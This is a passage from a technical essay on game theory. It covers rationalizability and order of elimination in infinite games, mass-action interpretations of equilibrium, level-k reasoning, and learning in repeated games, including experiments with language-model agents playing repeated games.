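$$P(\text{rival's price}>s)=\frac{a(100-a)}{s(100-s)}\qquad\text{for } a\le s<b.$$

This probability is 1 at $s=a$ and falls towards $\pi(a)/\pi(b)$ as $s$ approaches $b$. The remaining probability, $\pi(a)/\pi(b)$, is on $b$ itself.

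If the firm charges a price $s$ with $a \le s < b$, the chance of a tie is zero. Its expected profit is $\pi(s)$ times the chance that the rival charges more. This equals $\pi(a)$ for every such $s$, because the extra profit from a higher price exactly offsets the extra risk of being undercut. A price below $a$ always wins the market but earns less than $\pi(a)$. A price of $b$ earns only from ties, for an expected profit of $\pi(a)/2$, and a price above $b$ earns nothing. So $a$ is a best reply.

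For example, if $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 40, the firm believes that the rival charges exactly 40 with probability 2/3, and otherwise charges some price between 20 and 40.

| Firm's price | Profit if it undercuts the rival | Chance of undercutting | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 100% | 900 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 100% | 1,600 |
| 25 | 1,875 | 85.3% | 1,600 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 76.2% | 1,600 |
| 35 | 2,275 | 70.3% | 1,600 |
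| 40 | 2,400 | 0%, but a 66.7% chance of a tie | 800 |
| 45 | 2,475 | 0% | 0 |

This belief assigns probability only to prices below 50, and the same construction justifies each of those prices. Every price strictly between 0 and 50 is therefore rationalizable.

A price above 50 is never a best response. It does worse than 50 if it has any chance of selling, and if it has no chance, a low enough price does better. The first round therefore removes every price above 50. After that, a firm that charges 50 can earn something only if its rival also charges 50, and it would then do better to charge slightly less, so the second round removes 50.

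With mixed beliefs, Bernheim's and Pearce's procedures both keep every price below 50 but not 50 itself. They disagree with point beliefs, where Pearce's procedure keeps only 50. In Bernheim's procedure, every strategy that survives with point beliefs also survives with mixed beliefs, but this rule fails for Pearce's.

Some mixed beliefs cannot justify any price. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to charge 30 or 40. It will want to charge just under 30 or just under 40, and in either case it has no best reply. The same is true of any belief that spreads probability over finitely many prices, all of them 50 or less. Between two such prices, the firm's profit rises as its own price approaches the higher one, then drops suddenly when the two are equal. To justify a price below 50, a belief must spread some of its probability over infinitely many prices.

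### Why the price game has no equilibrium

Apt notes that this game has no pure equilibrium. It has no mixed one either. If it did, each firm would expect a positive profit, because it could always set a price low enough to have some chance of undercutting its rival. Every price it used, apart from a set of prices with zero total probability, would have to earn this same profit.

The ranges of prices that the two firms use must have the same top, because otherwise the firm with the higher top would sometimes charge a price at which it never sells anything. This common top, $b$, is at most 50, as shown above.

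If both firms charged $b$ with positive probability, either one could gain by charging slightly less and avoiding the tie. So at least one firm charges $b$ with probability zero. Its rival sometimes charges $b$ or prices arbitrarily close to it. At those prices the rival has almost no chance of selling, so its expected profit is close to zero, which contradicts the requirement that all its prices earn the same positive profit.

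The belief that justified a price of 20 avoids this contradiction because it puts probability 2/3 on the top price, 40. A firm with this belief would not charge 40 itself. A rival that charges 40 must have a different belief, in which the first firm sometimes charges more than 40. Justifying those prices requires beliefs that include still higher prices, and so on, with the prices approaching 50 but never reaching it. Rationalizability permits this, but an equilibrium doesn't, because the two firms can't both be right that the other's top price is higher than their own.

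Apt's *Order Independence and Rationalizability* cites a theorem of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg that guarantees a pure equilibrium if strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own choice. For choices on a line, quasi-concave means that the choices at least as good as any given one form an interval. The avoider's payoff is not quasi-concave. If the tracker is at 1/2, the only choices at least as good as 0 are 0 and 1, with a gap between them. That game has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one by a result of Glicksberg's that Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, uses for games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs.

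The price game fails two of these conditions. The set of prices isn't compact, because it comes arbitrarily close to 0 without including it, and profits jump when the two prices cross. If the firms could also charge 0, both charging 0 would be a pure equilibrium even though profits would still jump, because a firm can't earn anything at any price if its rival charges 0. For the same reason, every price from 0 to 100 would be a best reply to certainty that the rival will charge 0. Since 0 would also be a best reply to itself, adding this one strategy would make every price point-rationalizable, whereas none is in the original game.

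### Whole-number prices

If firms can charge only whole numbers from 1 to 100, every belief has a best reply. The price that remains is 1 under both point beliefs and mixed beliefs.

The first round removes every price above 50, as before. After that, let $t$ be the highest price left, and suppose it is at least 2. A firm that charges $t$ can earn something only if its rival also charges $t$. Let $m$ be the probability that the rival does. Charging $t$ then earns $m\,\pi(t)/2$, while charging $t-1$ earns at least $m\,\pi(t-1)$. If $m$ is positive, charging $t-1$ earns more, because $\pi(t-1)$ is more than half of $\pi(t)$ for every $t$ from 2 to 50. (The closest case is $t=2$, where a price of 1 earns 99 and a tie at 2 earns 98.) If $m$ is zero, charging $t$ earns nothing, while charging 1 earns at least 49.5. So the highest remaining price is never a best reply, and each round removes it.

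Each lower price is a firm's best reply if it is certain that its rival will charge exactly 1 more. Each of these later rounds therefore removes exactly one price, whether beliefs are point or mixed. After 50 rounds, only the price of 1 is left. It is the best reply to itself, so the procedure stops there, and the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge 1.

On the continuum, the argument fails because there is no highest remaining price once the second round has removed 50. Every price below 50 has surviving prices above it, and a firm's belief can give probability to those.

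A finer grid doesn't bring the finite prediction closer to the continuum one. If firms price in cents and 100 means 100 dollars, both procedures leave only a price of one cent. As the steps shrink further, the predicted price approaches 0, but on the continuum mixed beliefs allow any price below 50. In the tracker game, by contrast, the finite predictions converged to the infinite one.

For firms that reason only a few steps ahead, the continuum with mixed beliefs gives a better idea of what to expect than the end of the elimination does, even though real prices are in whole cents. The elimination needs 5,000 rounds to reach the lowest price, one cent, and each round assumes another level of reasoning about the rival. After 20 rounds, every price up to 49.81 remains.

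The same calculation gives another reason to distrust the empty result. On the cent grid, a firm that is certain its rival will charge 30.00 has a best reply, 29.99. After a few rounds of elimination, almost every price below 50 survives under point beliefs, just as under mixed beliefs. On the continuum, no price survives under point beliefs, because there is no highest price below the rival's.

### When the result depends on the order of removal

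In a finite game, the same strategies survive whether one removes the unjustified ones all at once or a few at a time. This isn't always true of infinite games. In one of Apt's examples, two players each name a natural number and receive that amount, whatever the other does. No number is a best reply to anything, because the next number is always better. If each player removes every number at once, nothing is left. But the players could instead remove every number except one, such as 7, in the first round. That number would then survive under Pearce's procedure, which compares a strategy only with those that remain.

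The price game with point beliefs has the same problem. Pearce's procedure leaves 50 if the first round removes every unjustified price. Apt shows that it leaves nothing if the first round removes fewer prices, only those above 50. Each firm then still has every price up to 50, and no price is a best reply to any of these, so the second round removes them all.

Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance*, study the same issue for the removal of strictly dominated strategies. They find that the result can depend on the order of removal or be empty, and that the procedure can create "spurious" equilibria, which are equilibria of the reduced game but not of the original one. Apt gives an example of a spurious equilibrium. Two players each choose a number above 0 and up to 100 and receive their own number, except that both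 get nothing if both choose 100. Any number below 100 is strictly dominated by a slightly larger one that is still below 100. Only 100 is undominated, because it is the best choice whenever the other player chooses less. Removing all the dominated numbers in one round leaves both players with only 100, so both get nothing. This is trivially an equilibrium of the reduced game, but in the original game either player would gain by choosing any other number.

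Dufwenberg and Stegeman also give conditions that prevent these failures:

- If every player always has a best reply, spurious equilibria can't appear.
- If strategy sets are compact and payoffs are upper semicontinuous in the player's own choice, the order doesn't matter.
- If strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in everyone's choices, the procedure also leaves every player something.

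Upper semicontinuity means that a player's payoff can't suddenly drop when the player's choice reaches a value it has been approaching. The price game violates this, because a firm earns more as it raises its price towards its rival's, but loses half the profit when the prices meet. *On the maximal reduction of games* (Patriche, 2013) identifies a class of games with discontinuous payoffs in which the order still doesn't matter.

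Another remedy is to compare strategies with those in the original game, as Bernheim does. Suppose each strategy in some collection is a best reply, in the original game, to a belief about other strategies in the collection. Then no order of removal eliminates any of them, because the first one removed would still be a best reply to a belief about strategies that remain. All orders therefore end with the largest such collection, which may be empty. Apt concludes that when some beliefs have no best reply, only this version of rationalizability is meaningful.

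*Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (Chen, Long and Luo, 2005) adopts the same remedy for strict dominance. The result doesn't depend on the order of elimination either, but the paper gives an example in which the procedure still creates a spurious equilibrium, meaning a profile that is an equilibrium of the reduced game but not of the original.

### When infinitely many rounds are not enough

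The definitions of $P$ and $R$ in the previous section keep the strategies that survive rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on. In some infinite games, a strategy can survive every one of these rounds even though no belief justifies it. Zoble credits Lipman (1994) with this discovery. Lipman's example has two players with mixed beliefs, and Apt constructs a simpler one with point beliefs.

In Apt's game, each player chooses a natural number (including 0) or a wildcard. The first player wants its number to be one higher than the second player's, and the second player wants to match the first player's number. If the opponent picks a number, the wildcard earns as much as the best number would. But if the opponent plays the wildcard, a player who picks a number earns that number, so a larger number is always better and there is no best reply.

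Round 1 eliminates the first player's 0, because it is never one higher than a number the second player could choose. Round 2 eliminates the second player's 0, because the second player no longer has a reason to choose it. Round 3 eliminates the first player's 1, which was a best reply only to the second player's 0. Continuing this way eventually eliminates every number. The wildcard survives every round because it is a best reply to any remaining number.

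After infinitely many rounds, only the two wildcards are left, and neither is a best reply to the other, so one more round removes them both. The extra round matters because a player that is sure its opponent reasons correctly to every level must rule out every number. It is then certain that its opponent will play the wildcard, to which it has no best reply.

Bernheim's assumptions of compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs rule this out. Suppose a strategy survives every numbered round, so that in each round some belief about the remaining strategies justifies it. By compactness, some of these beliefs approach a limit, which concerns only strategies that survive every round. By continuity, the strategy is also a best reply to this limiting belief. In the wildcard game, the beliefs that justify the wildcard assign probability one to larger and larger numbers, so they have no limit.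 Without compactness, the delay can be much longer than one round. Zoble cites an example of Arieli's, with continuous payoffs but strategy sets that aren't compact, in which even continuing for countably many rounds past the numbered ones is not enough.

### Games with a lowest or highest integer

Small changes to an infinite strategy set can also decide whether elimination removes everything or nothing. In one of Zoble's examples, two players each choose a natural number, and a player earns 1 if its number is higher than the other's and 0 otherwise. The number 0 can never win, so the first round removes it. After that, 1 can't win either. Each round removes the lowest remaining number, so every number is eventually removed.

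Now let the players choose any integer, including negative ones, and let the lower integer win. Every integer is a best reply to certainty that the opponent will choose the next one up, so elimination never removes any integer, with either point beliefs or mixed beliefs.

The two games differ in whether some strategy is worse than all the others. In the highest-number game, the smallest natural number is such a strategy, so elimination starts there. The lowest-integer game has no worst strategy, so elimination can't start. Whether a game rewards high or low numbers doesn't matter, since reversing the signs turns a lowest-integer game into a highest-integer game.

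Neither game has an equilibrium, even a mixed one. Against any mixed strategy, a player can win with probability as close to 1 as it likes by choosing an extreme enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible. A forecaster using equilibrium would have no prediction in either game. With rationalizability, the forecaster would rule out every choice in one game and none in the other.

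### When elimination still matches common belief in rationality

In finite games, and in games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, the strategies that survive elimination are exactly those consistent with common belief in rationality. Zoble reports that Arieli (2010) extended this result to all games with continuous, bounded payoffs whose strategy sets are Polish spaces, provided that elimination continues for as many rounds as necessary. A Polish space is, roughly, a set with a notion of distance, no missing limits, and a countable list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. Intervals, the integers and the set of all computer programs can all be treated as Polish spaces.

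It is easy to show that every strategy consistent with common belief in rationality survives elimination. Each such strategy is a best reply to a belief about other strategies that are also consistent with common belief in rationality, so no round removes any of them. The converse, that every surviving strategy is consistent with common belief in rationality, is harder to show. Each surviving strategy has some belief that justifies it, but a player also needs a joint belief about the opponent's strategy and the belief behind it, and this joint belief must have well-defined probabilities.

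Zoble gives a counterexample that uses the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 2. The number 0 is a best reply only to the belief that the opponent's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Any other number $x$ up to 1 is a best reply only to certainty that the opponent will choose a particular number $\phi(x)$. Numbers above 1 are never best replies. So every number from 0 to 1 survives elimination.

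To justify 0, a player must spread its belief evenly over the opponent's choices $x$ and believe that an opponent who chooses $x$ is certain of $\phi(x)$. Zoble constructs a $\phi$ so irregular that no probability distribution satisfies both conditions. Choosing 0 is therefore rationalizable but not consistent with common belief in rationality.

Games with less erratic payoffs don't have this problem. Zoble proves that the two ideas agree whenever payoffs are bounded, strategy sets are locally compact Polish spaces, and each payoff function is the point-by-point limit of a sequence of continuous functions. A space is locally compact if every point has a compact region around it, as in any interval on a line.

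The price game meets these conditions even though its payoffs jump. One can replace the sudden change at a tie with a steep slope that passes through an even split when the prices are equal. As the slope gets steeper, each firm's profit at each pair of prices approaches its profit in the actual game. Arieli's theorem requires continuous payoffs, so it doesn't cover the price game, but Zoble's does. Two firms can therefore each be rational, and believe in each other's rationality at every level, and still charge any price below 50, so the wide range of predicted prices is not a fault of the elimination procedure.

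## When does an equilibrium describe play in a mixed population?

In the price game, each firm can be rational, believe that its rival is rational too, and still be wrong about what the rival will charge. Nash equilibrium rules out such mistakes, which is a strong assumption for two strangers who meet once. The assumption is easier to defend for large pools of players, where a player only needs to know how common each choice is and can learn this from experience.

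### Nash's two populations

The pools that Osborne uses to explain mixed equilibria go back to Nash's doctoral thesis of 1950. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues point out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994) that Nash introduced this "mass action" interpretation on page 21 of the thesis and never published it elsewhere. Like Osborne's, his account draws players at random from a separate pool for each role. The members only gather evidence about how well each pure strategy does, without needing to understand the whole game or reason about one another. The share of each pool that plays each strategy stays stable.

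Suppose a fraction $p$ of the column pool plays X, and every row player chooses a best reply to $p$. If every column player also chooses a best reply to the row pool's shares, the two sets of shares pass Osborne's check for a mixed equilibrium, although no member randomizes.

This argument requires players to have accurate beliefs about the other pool's shares and to play best replies to those beliefs. With three or more roles, it also requires the draws to be independent, which can fail if agents that run the same model tend to meet each other. Nash expected only an approximate equilibrium, because the players' information, their use of it and the stability of the shares would all be imperfect.

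The converter game shows that best replies alone don't keep play stable. H is a best reply to a column pool whose members are wrong about the row players. Once the column players notice that the row pool plays H, they switch to Z. The row players then switch too, because they can earn 3 from A or B instead of 2 from H.

Equilibrium can also fail to describe play when both players come from the same small pool. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population “Mass-Action” and Evolutionary Stability*, consider a game in which two players from one pool each earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. An even split is an equilibrium if the pool is infinite. In a pool of ten, each player has four possible opponents who make the same choice and five who make the opposite one, so it gains on average by switching. The gain is $1/(n-1)$ in a pool of $n$ players, which is positive in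 any finite pool but only about 0.001 with 1,000 players.

When players do better by making different choices, the same effect helps keep the pool mixed, because each player meets slightly fewer copies of itself. Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that in symmetric games with two choices, an equilibrium in which both choices occur survives in a finite pool exactly when each choice is a best reply to the other. This condition is equivalent to neutral stability, a condition from evolutionary biology under which no small group of invaders does better than the incumbents. The equivalence fails with three choices. The problem doesn't arise if each role has its own pool, as in Nash's account, because nobody meets a member of its own pool.

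### Mistakes that experience doesn't correct

Play can be stable even when beliefs are wrong. Suppose 90% of the column pool in the A/B/H game plays X, but every row player thinks the split is even and plays H. H earns 2 against either choice, so row players who see only their own payoffs never learn the true split, or that A would earn them 2.7 on average. The column players earn nothing whatever they do, so they have no reason to change either.

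This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since H is a best reply only if the share of X is between 1/3 and 2/3. It resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed in 1993 for games in which players move in turn. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the moves its opponents make, but may be wrong about what those opponents would do in situations that never arise. The row players' error in the A/B/H game persists for a similar reason, because their own choice prevents them from seeing the evidence against it.

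Members of the same pool can also keep different beliefs. If a few row players start to play A, every column player will prefer X and switch to it. The row players that choose A then earn 3 each time. The rest can go on playing H for 2, because their payoffs haven't changed. They would learn that A earns more by trying it or by seeing the others' results, but a player that believes in an even split expects A to earn it half a point less than H each time. So a forecaster who sees a pool settle should check what its members can observe before treating their behaviour as an equilibrium.

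### How far do the others reason?

Players who meet a pool for the first time have no experience to draw on. Level-$k$ models and cognitive hierarchy models give them beliefs about how deeply the other players reason. Both start with naive level-0 players, and players at higher levels choose best replies to their beliefs. In a level-$k$ model, a player of level $k$ is certain that everyone else is at level $k-1$. In a cognitive hierarchy model, it believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The first is a point belief about depth of reasoning and the second is a mixed belief. (Even in a level-$k$ model, a level-1 player can be unsure which choice a level-0 opponent will make.)

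The usual example is a game in which many people each guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to 2/3 of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Suppose level-0 guesses average 50 and the group is so large that one guess hardly affects the average. A level-1 player guesses 2/3 of 50, or 33.3, in both models. In the level-$k$ model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, so it guesses 22.2.

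Cognitive hierarchy models usually assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level $k$ is

$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the mean level. If $\tau$ is 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player considers only these two levels, so it believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of $0.4\times 50+0.6\times 33.3=40$ and guesses 26.7.

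| Level | Guess in the level-$k$ model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Very high | 0 | 22.3 |

Deep reasoning leads to the equilibrium in the level-$k$ model but not in the cognitive hierarchy model, because in the latter even the deepest reasoners believe that some players are naive. If the pool follows the Poisson distribution, the average guess is about 33.5 and the best guess is 22.3. A player that reasons perfectly and knows the pool should therefore choose a guess far from the equilibrium.

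A mixed belief isn't always more accurate, though. In this pool, the level-$k$ player's guess of 22.2 is almost exactly right, while the cognitive hierarchy player's 26.7 is too high. The level-$k$ player ignores both the naive players and those at level 2 or above, and the two errors nearly cancel. The cognitive hierarchy player ignores only those at level 2 or above, so nothing offsets that error.

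Human guesses are also far from 0. The first guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments averaged about 36. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game in 2005, more than 19,000 people took part and the average was 33, close to the 33.5 of a Poisson pool with a mean of 1.5. But many guesses clustered at 33.3 and a smaller number at 22.2, and only the level-$k$ model predicts the cluster at 22.2.

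Both models assume that a player can work out what everyone at the levels it considers will do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, test this assumption by allowing that people may think their opponent reasons further than they do. Participants chose an action in each of several games and then stated how much playing each game was worth to them. In one game, the opponent had a choice that was best whatever the participant did. In another, participants needed a model of the opponent's reasoning to predict its choice. Both models predict that anyone who believes the opponent is rational will value the second game more.

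About half of the choices contradicted this prediction, as did 64% of those made by participants who believed their opponent was rational. Those choices could still be best replies to some belief about what a rational opponent might do, so two rounds of elimination with mixed beliefs allow them. Halevy and colleagues also varied whether the opponent was an economics PhD student or an undergraduate, and about 72% of participants reasoned the same way against both. So even for people, a distribution over levels leaves out much of the variety in a real pool.

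### When does repeated play make beliefs accurate?

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which players who meet repeatedly learn to predict each other. Each player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the plans its opponents might follow. A plan specifies what to do after every possible history of play. The player updates its prior by Bayes' rule and always chooses a best reply to its current belief. If the prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the players' actual plans, then predictions become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

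A simple case shows why a grain of truth is enough. Suppose an opponent has two possible actions and follows one of 1,000 deterministic plans, which the player considers equally likely. Each round, the player predicts the action that at least half of the remaining plans prescribe, so every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them. After nine mistakes at most one plan is left, so the player can never make a tenth. The player may still not know which plan the opponent is following, because several plans could agree on every round that is played and differ only on histories that never occur.

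The opponent can be learning too, because a learning rule is a plan that maps histories to actions. But its plan may then respond to the player's own attempts to learn, which makes the grain of truth hard to guarantee. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that players can't in general learn each other's plans and also choose best replies after every possible history. In 2022, Thomas Norman showed that this conflict disappears in many games if players only have to predict and respond well along the path that play actually takes.

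Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts these results to agents built on language models. Such agents choose partly at random and often don't maximize expected payoff, so Kang replaces exact best replies with a weaker rule. The agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's plan according to its current probabilities and chooses a best reply to it. It therefore acts on a point belief drawn from its mixed belief.

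This rule can be costly while the agent is unsure. In the A/B/H game, a row player that gives equal probability to "always X" and "always Y" will draw one of them and play A or B. It earns 1.5 on average and never plays H, which would earn 2. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Kang shows that the expected loss is at most

$$D=1-\sum_g p(g)^2,$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of hypothesis $g$. This is the chance that two independent draws would differ. It is 0.5 for an even split between two hypotheses and 0.02 when one of them has probability 0.99. So the loss vanishes if the agent eventually becomes nearly certain, or if the remaining hypotheses all lead to the same decision.

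The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of plans that includes the opponent's true plan. Its probability eventually concentrates on plans that are equivalent to the true one for its own decisions.
- The game isn't of a type that Norman calls MM*.

The last condition depends on two payoffs for each player. The first is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to by using mixed strategies, given that the player best replies to them. The second is the highest payoff the player can get by committing to a pure strategy, if the others respond with whichever of their best replies is worst for the player. A game is MM* if the second payoff is lower than the first for every player. In Matching Pennies, with payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the first payoff is 1/2 and the second is 0 for both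 players. The game is therefore MM*, so the theorem does not cover this standard example of a mixed equilibrium.

The condition does not exclude every game without a pure equilibrium, although Kang says that it intuitively does. For example, the game between the tracker and the avoider has no pure equilibrium when both choose from 0, 1/2 and 1. But it is not MM*, because the tracker can commit to 1/2 and lose only 1/4, which is the most the avoider can make it lose anyway.

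Under these assumptions, and if the agents carry out the plans they select, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. More exactly, for any $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1 there is a time after which the distribution of future play is always within $\varepsilon$ of the distribution that some $\varepsilon$-equilibrium would produce. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own plan. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes or determine which equilibrium will emerge. Repeated games often have many equilibria, so a forecaster may still not know whether to expect cooperation.

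### What the experiments test

Kang ran two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B against each other in five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game about sales promotions. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, after which the game continued with probability 0.75 each round. Kang did 20 runs for each game and procedure, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

In the first procedure, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own. In the third, the sampling rule, the model named one plan from a menu, and the procedure simulated possible replies to that plan and picked the best one.

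| Procedure | Any equilibrium outcome | Named cooperative path | Any equilibrium outcome, payoffs unknown | Named cooperative path, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 69–100% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| Sample a plan, then reply | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 73–79% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look because in four of the games, two of the four possible outcomes counted as success, so random play would have scored 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted.

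The named cooperative path is a harder test, and only the sampling rule passed it. But the prompt described the path and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it, and the plan was one of the options they were given. Kang therefore treats success as evidence that an agent can carry out a cooperative plan when it already has favourable beliefs. It doesn't show that agents with unrelated priors would arrive at the same plan. In the last two columns, the agents observed their own payoffs only with noise, and the sampling rule departed from the named path in about a quarter of the scored rounds.

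### What if the opponents keep changing?

Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover a mixed population directly, because the same agents face each other throughout. If an agent meets an anonymous new opponent each round, it can treat the pool as one opponent that plays X with probability $p$. This works if the pool is stable and the agent's menu of possible opponent plans includes ones that randomize. The menus in Kang's experiments contain only deterministic plans, and play from a mixed pool will eventually rule out all of them. For example, seeing one X and one Y rules out both "always X" and "always Y".

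Predicting one action and replying to it doesn't solve the problem either. Kang proves that this procedure leads to an equilibrium of the single-round game when all players use it and learn to predict the path of play, but notes that the argument fails if opponents actually randomize. A row player that uses this procedure will never choose H, just as with best response dynamics.

Random rematching also changes which outcomes are equilibria. In four of the five games in the experiments, the cooperative path depends on a player punishing an opponent that departs from it. The player can't do this if the two never meet again and nobody else hears about the departure. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The fifth game doesn't depend on punishment, because the players take turns between two equilibria of the single round.

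If the pool's composition changes, past experience can even be harmful. Suppose a row player has met 200 column players, 60% of which played X, so it rightly chooses H. An update then raises the share of X to 80%, which makes A the best reply. If the row player weights all its observations equally, its estimate of X's share won't pass 2/3 until it has met about 100 more opponents, and until then it loses 0.4 per encounter. Giving more weight to recent encounters would shorten the delay but make the estimate noisier while the pool is stable.

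The estimate eventually recovers after a single update, but if updates keep coming, there may be no time after which the row player's beliefs stay accurate. In theory, a prior could still contain a grain of truth by including plans that change at the right dates. For a pool of deployed agents, it would have to give positive probability to the behaviour of models not yet released.

Short relationships cause a similar difficulty even if the agent can recognize its opponents. The player with 1,000 candidate plans might need nine mistakes to identify each opponent, and a five-round relationship could end well before that. The player can carry its knowledge of how common each plan is from one relationship to the next. This gives it a better prior for the next opponent, but that prior is still a mixed belief.

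### Replying to the last choice

Players who follow best response dynamics don't need a prior or any knowledge of the others' payoffs. Bernheim showed that their choices still get close to the point-rationalizable strategies if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. But their choices may never reach an equilibrium.

In the Cournot market with three firms and no costs, for example, all three can alternate between producing 0.4 and 0.1 forever, because 0.1 is the best reply when both rivals produce 0.4, and 0.4 is the best reply when both produce 0.1. Average output is 0.25, as in equilibrium, but each firm loses an average of 0.005 per period instead of earning the equilibrium profit of 0.0625. A forecaster who compared only average behaviour with the equilibrium would think the prediction had succeeded.

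Bernheim doubts that repetition leads to equilibrium. If players don't know that the game is being repeated, nothing connects one play to the next. If they do know, they are playing a larger game, and choosing a strategy for that game is again a one-time decision. This is a good objection to using the equilibrium of a single round to predict a long relationship between two players. It is weaker for a large anonymous pool, because a player there can learn from past encounters without expecting its choices to influence future opponents.

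### Beliefs about beliefs

Equilibrium predictions can also depend on beliefs that no forecaster could measure. Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* with a game by Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each earns $\theta$. A player that attacks alone earns $\theta-1$, and a player that stays out earns 0. If it is common knowledge that $\theta$ is 0.4, attacking is worthwhile when the other player attacks with probability above 0.6. The game then has an equilibrium in which both attack and another in which both stay out.

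Now suppose that $\theta$ is either 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability, and that only the first player observes it. If it is 0.4, the first player's computer sends a message, the second player's computer confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

If the second player receives nothing, either $\theta$ is −0.4, which had probability 1/2, or the first message got lost, which had probability 1/4. The second player therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that $\theta$ is −0.4, in which case the first player will certainly stay out. The chance of an attack is at most 1/3, so the second player stays out too. If the first player sends a message and hears nothing back, there is a 2/3 chance that the message never arrived. The second player would then stay out, so the first player does as well.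 The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so staying out is the only rationalizable choice even after 50 confirmations.

If the other possible value of $\theta$ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, the result reverses. Attacking is always best when $\theta$ is 1.2, so each player thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other will attack, and both attack after any number of messages. After 50 confirmations, the players in both versions know that $\theta$ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. A forecaster who could check only those levels couldn't tell which version the players were in, and so couldn't predict whether they would attack.

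Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this problem is general. In a model with finitely many possible states of belief, one can adjust a player's beliefs so that any given rationalizable action becomes its only rationalizable one. The adjustment can be tiny at every level of belief up to any chosen level. The result requires that each action be strictly dominant under some possible payoff function. A prediction is therefore robust to such changes only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, so assuming equilibrium, or any stricter version of it, adds no robust predictions.

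One reply is to define a small change more strictly. In Rubinstein's game, $\theta$ had only a 1/2 chance of being 0.4 before the messages began, whereas in the original game it was certain to be 0.4. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require these prior probabilities to be close as well. Staying out is then still the only rationalizable choice in some nearby game, but attacking is not the only rationalizable choice in any. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this approach suits cases with a real earlier stage and known probabilities, but they are interested in cases without one. Random draws from a known pool look more like the first kind. A forecaster may be able to measure how many agents have unusual payoffs, and if there are very few, Kajii and Morris's standard seems the better one, provided the agents also know the pool's make-up.

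Other theorists define two states of belief as close only if they lead to similar behaviour. This removes the sudden jumps by definition and shows how precisely a forecaster would need to know the players' beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs easier to measure.

A forecaster can also rule out some payoffs. If everyone knows that $\theta$ is strictly between 0 and 1, neither action is ever dominant, so the chain of reasoning in Rubinstein's game cannot start. Weinstein and Yildiz agree that such assumptions allow more precise predictions. For agents from many developers, the forecaster would need evidence that no agent has the excluded payoffs, and that the agents know this about one another.

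Limited reasoning also offers some protection, because the actions that survive $k$ rounds of elimination depend only on a player's first $k$ levels of belief. Doubts at the fiftieth level therefore can't affect a player that reasons through three levels. But in Rubinstein's game, such a player can still justify either action after 50 confirmations, so the forecaster would need other evidence to predict its choice.

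## What changes when many opponents run the same model?

A player with several opponents may know how often each chooses action X but not how often they all choose it together. Nash's account of large populations assumes that opponents choose independently, which is doubtful if they run the same language model.

### Why theorists disagreed about correlated beliefs

Bernheim requires independent beliefs about different opponents because, in a purely noncooperative game, they choose separately and can't affect each other.

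In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) consider it appropriate to treat opponents' choices as independent in a laboratory, where an experimenter puts the players in separate rooms and the game's description includes anything that could link their choices. Elsewhere, players may respond to common events that the description leaves out. Correlated beliefs allow for such events without listing them.

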